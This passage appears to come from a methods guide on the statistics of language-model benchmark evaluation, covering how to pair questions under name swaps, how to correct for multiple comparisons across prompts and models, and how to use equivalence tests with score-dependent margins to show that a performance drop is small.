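When names are swapped, each question should be paired with the ordinary question that has the same meaning, not the one with the same names. Under the QSTRBench swap, for example, the question about EC followed by NTPP is about EQ followed by TPPi, so it should be paired with the ordinary question about EQ followed by TPPi.

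Five prompts allow ten pairwise comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 40%. It is best to choose the main comparisons in advance and adjust the significance levels for the rest. Chandrahas adjusted for all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were then no longer significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions.

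### Showing that a drop is small

A drop that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose replacing the names in 80 questions makes six results worse and six better. The measured drop is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −8.5 to 8.5 points, so the true drop could easily be 5 points or more.

To claim that names make little difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin below which a difference would not matter. With a margin of 5 points, the usual method tests separately whether the data rule out a drop of 5 points or more and a gain of 5 points or more. The model passes if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. In the example, that interval runs from −7.1 to 7.1, so the model does not pass. If names made no difference overall but 15% of individual results still changed, the model would have an 80%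 chance of passing with about 510 questions.

The margin should also depend on the model's score. Bisharat and colleagues found a drop of 0.0 points for GPT-5 when they graded specifications by behaviour, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to 2.9. This result passes with a 5-point margin, but GPT-5 got only 10.9% of the specifications right, so a 5-point drop would be almost half of its score. With a margin of a quarter of its score, or 2.7 points, it would narrowly fail.
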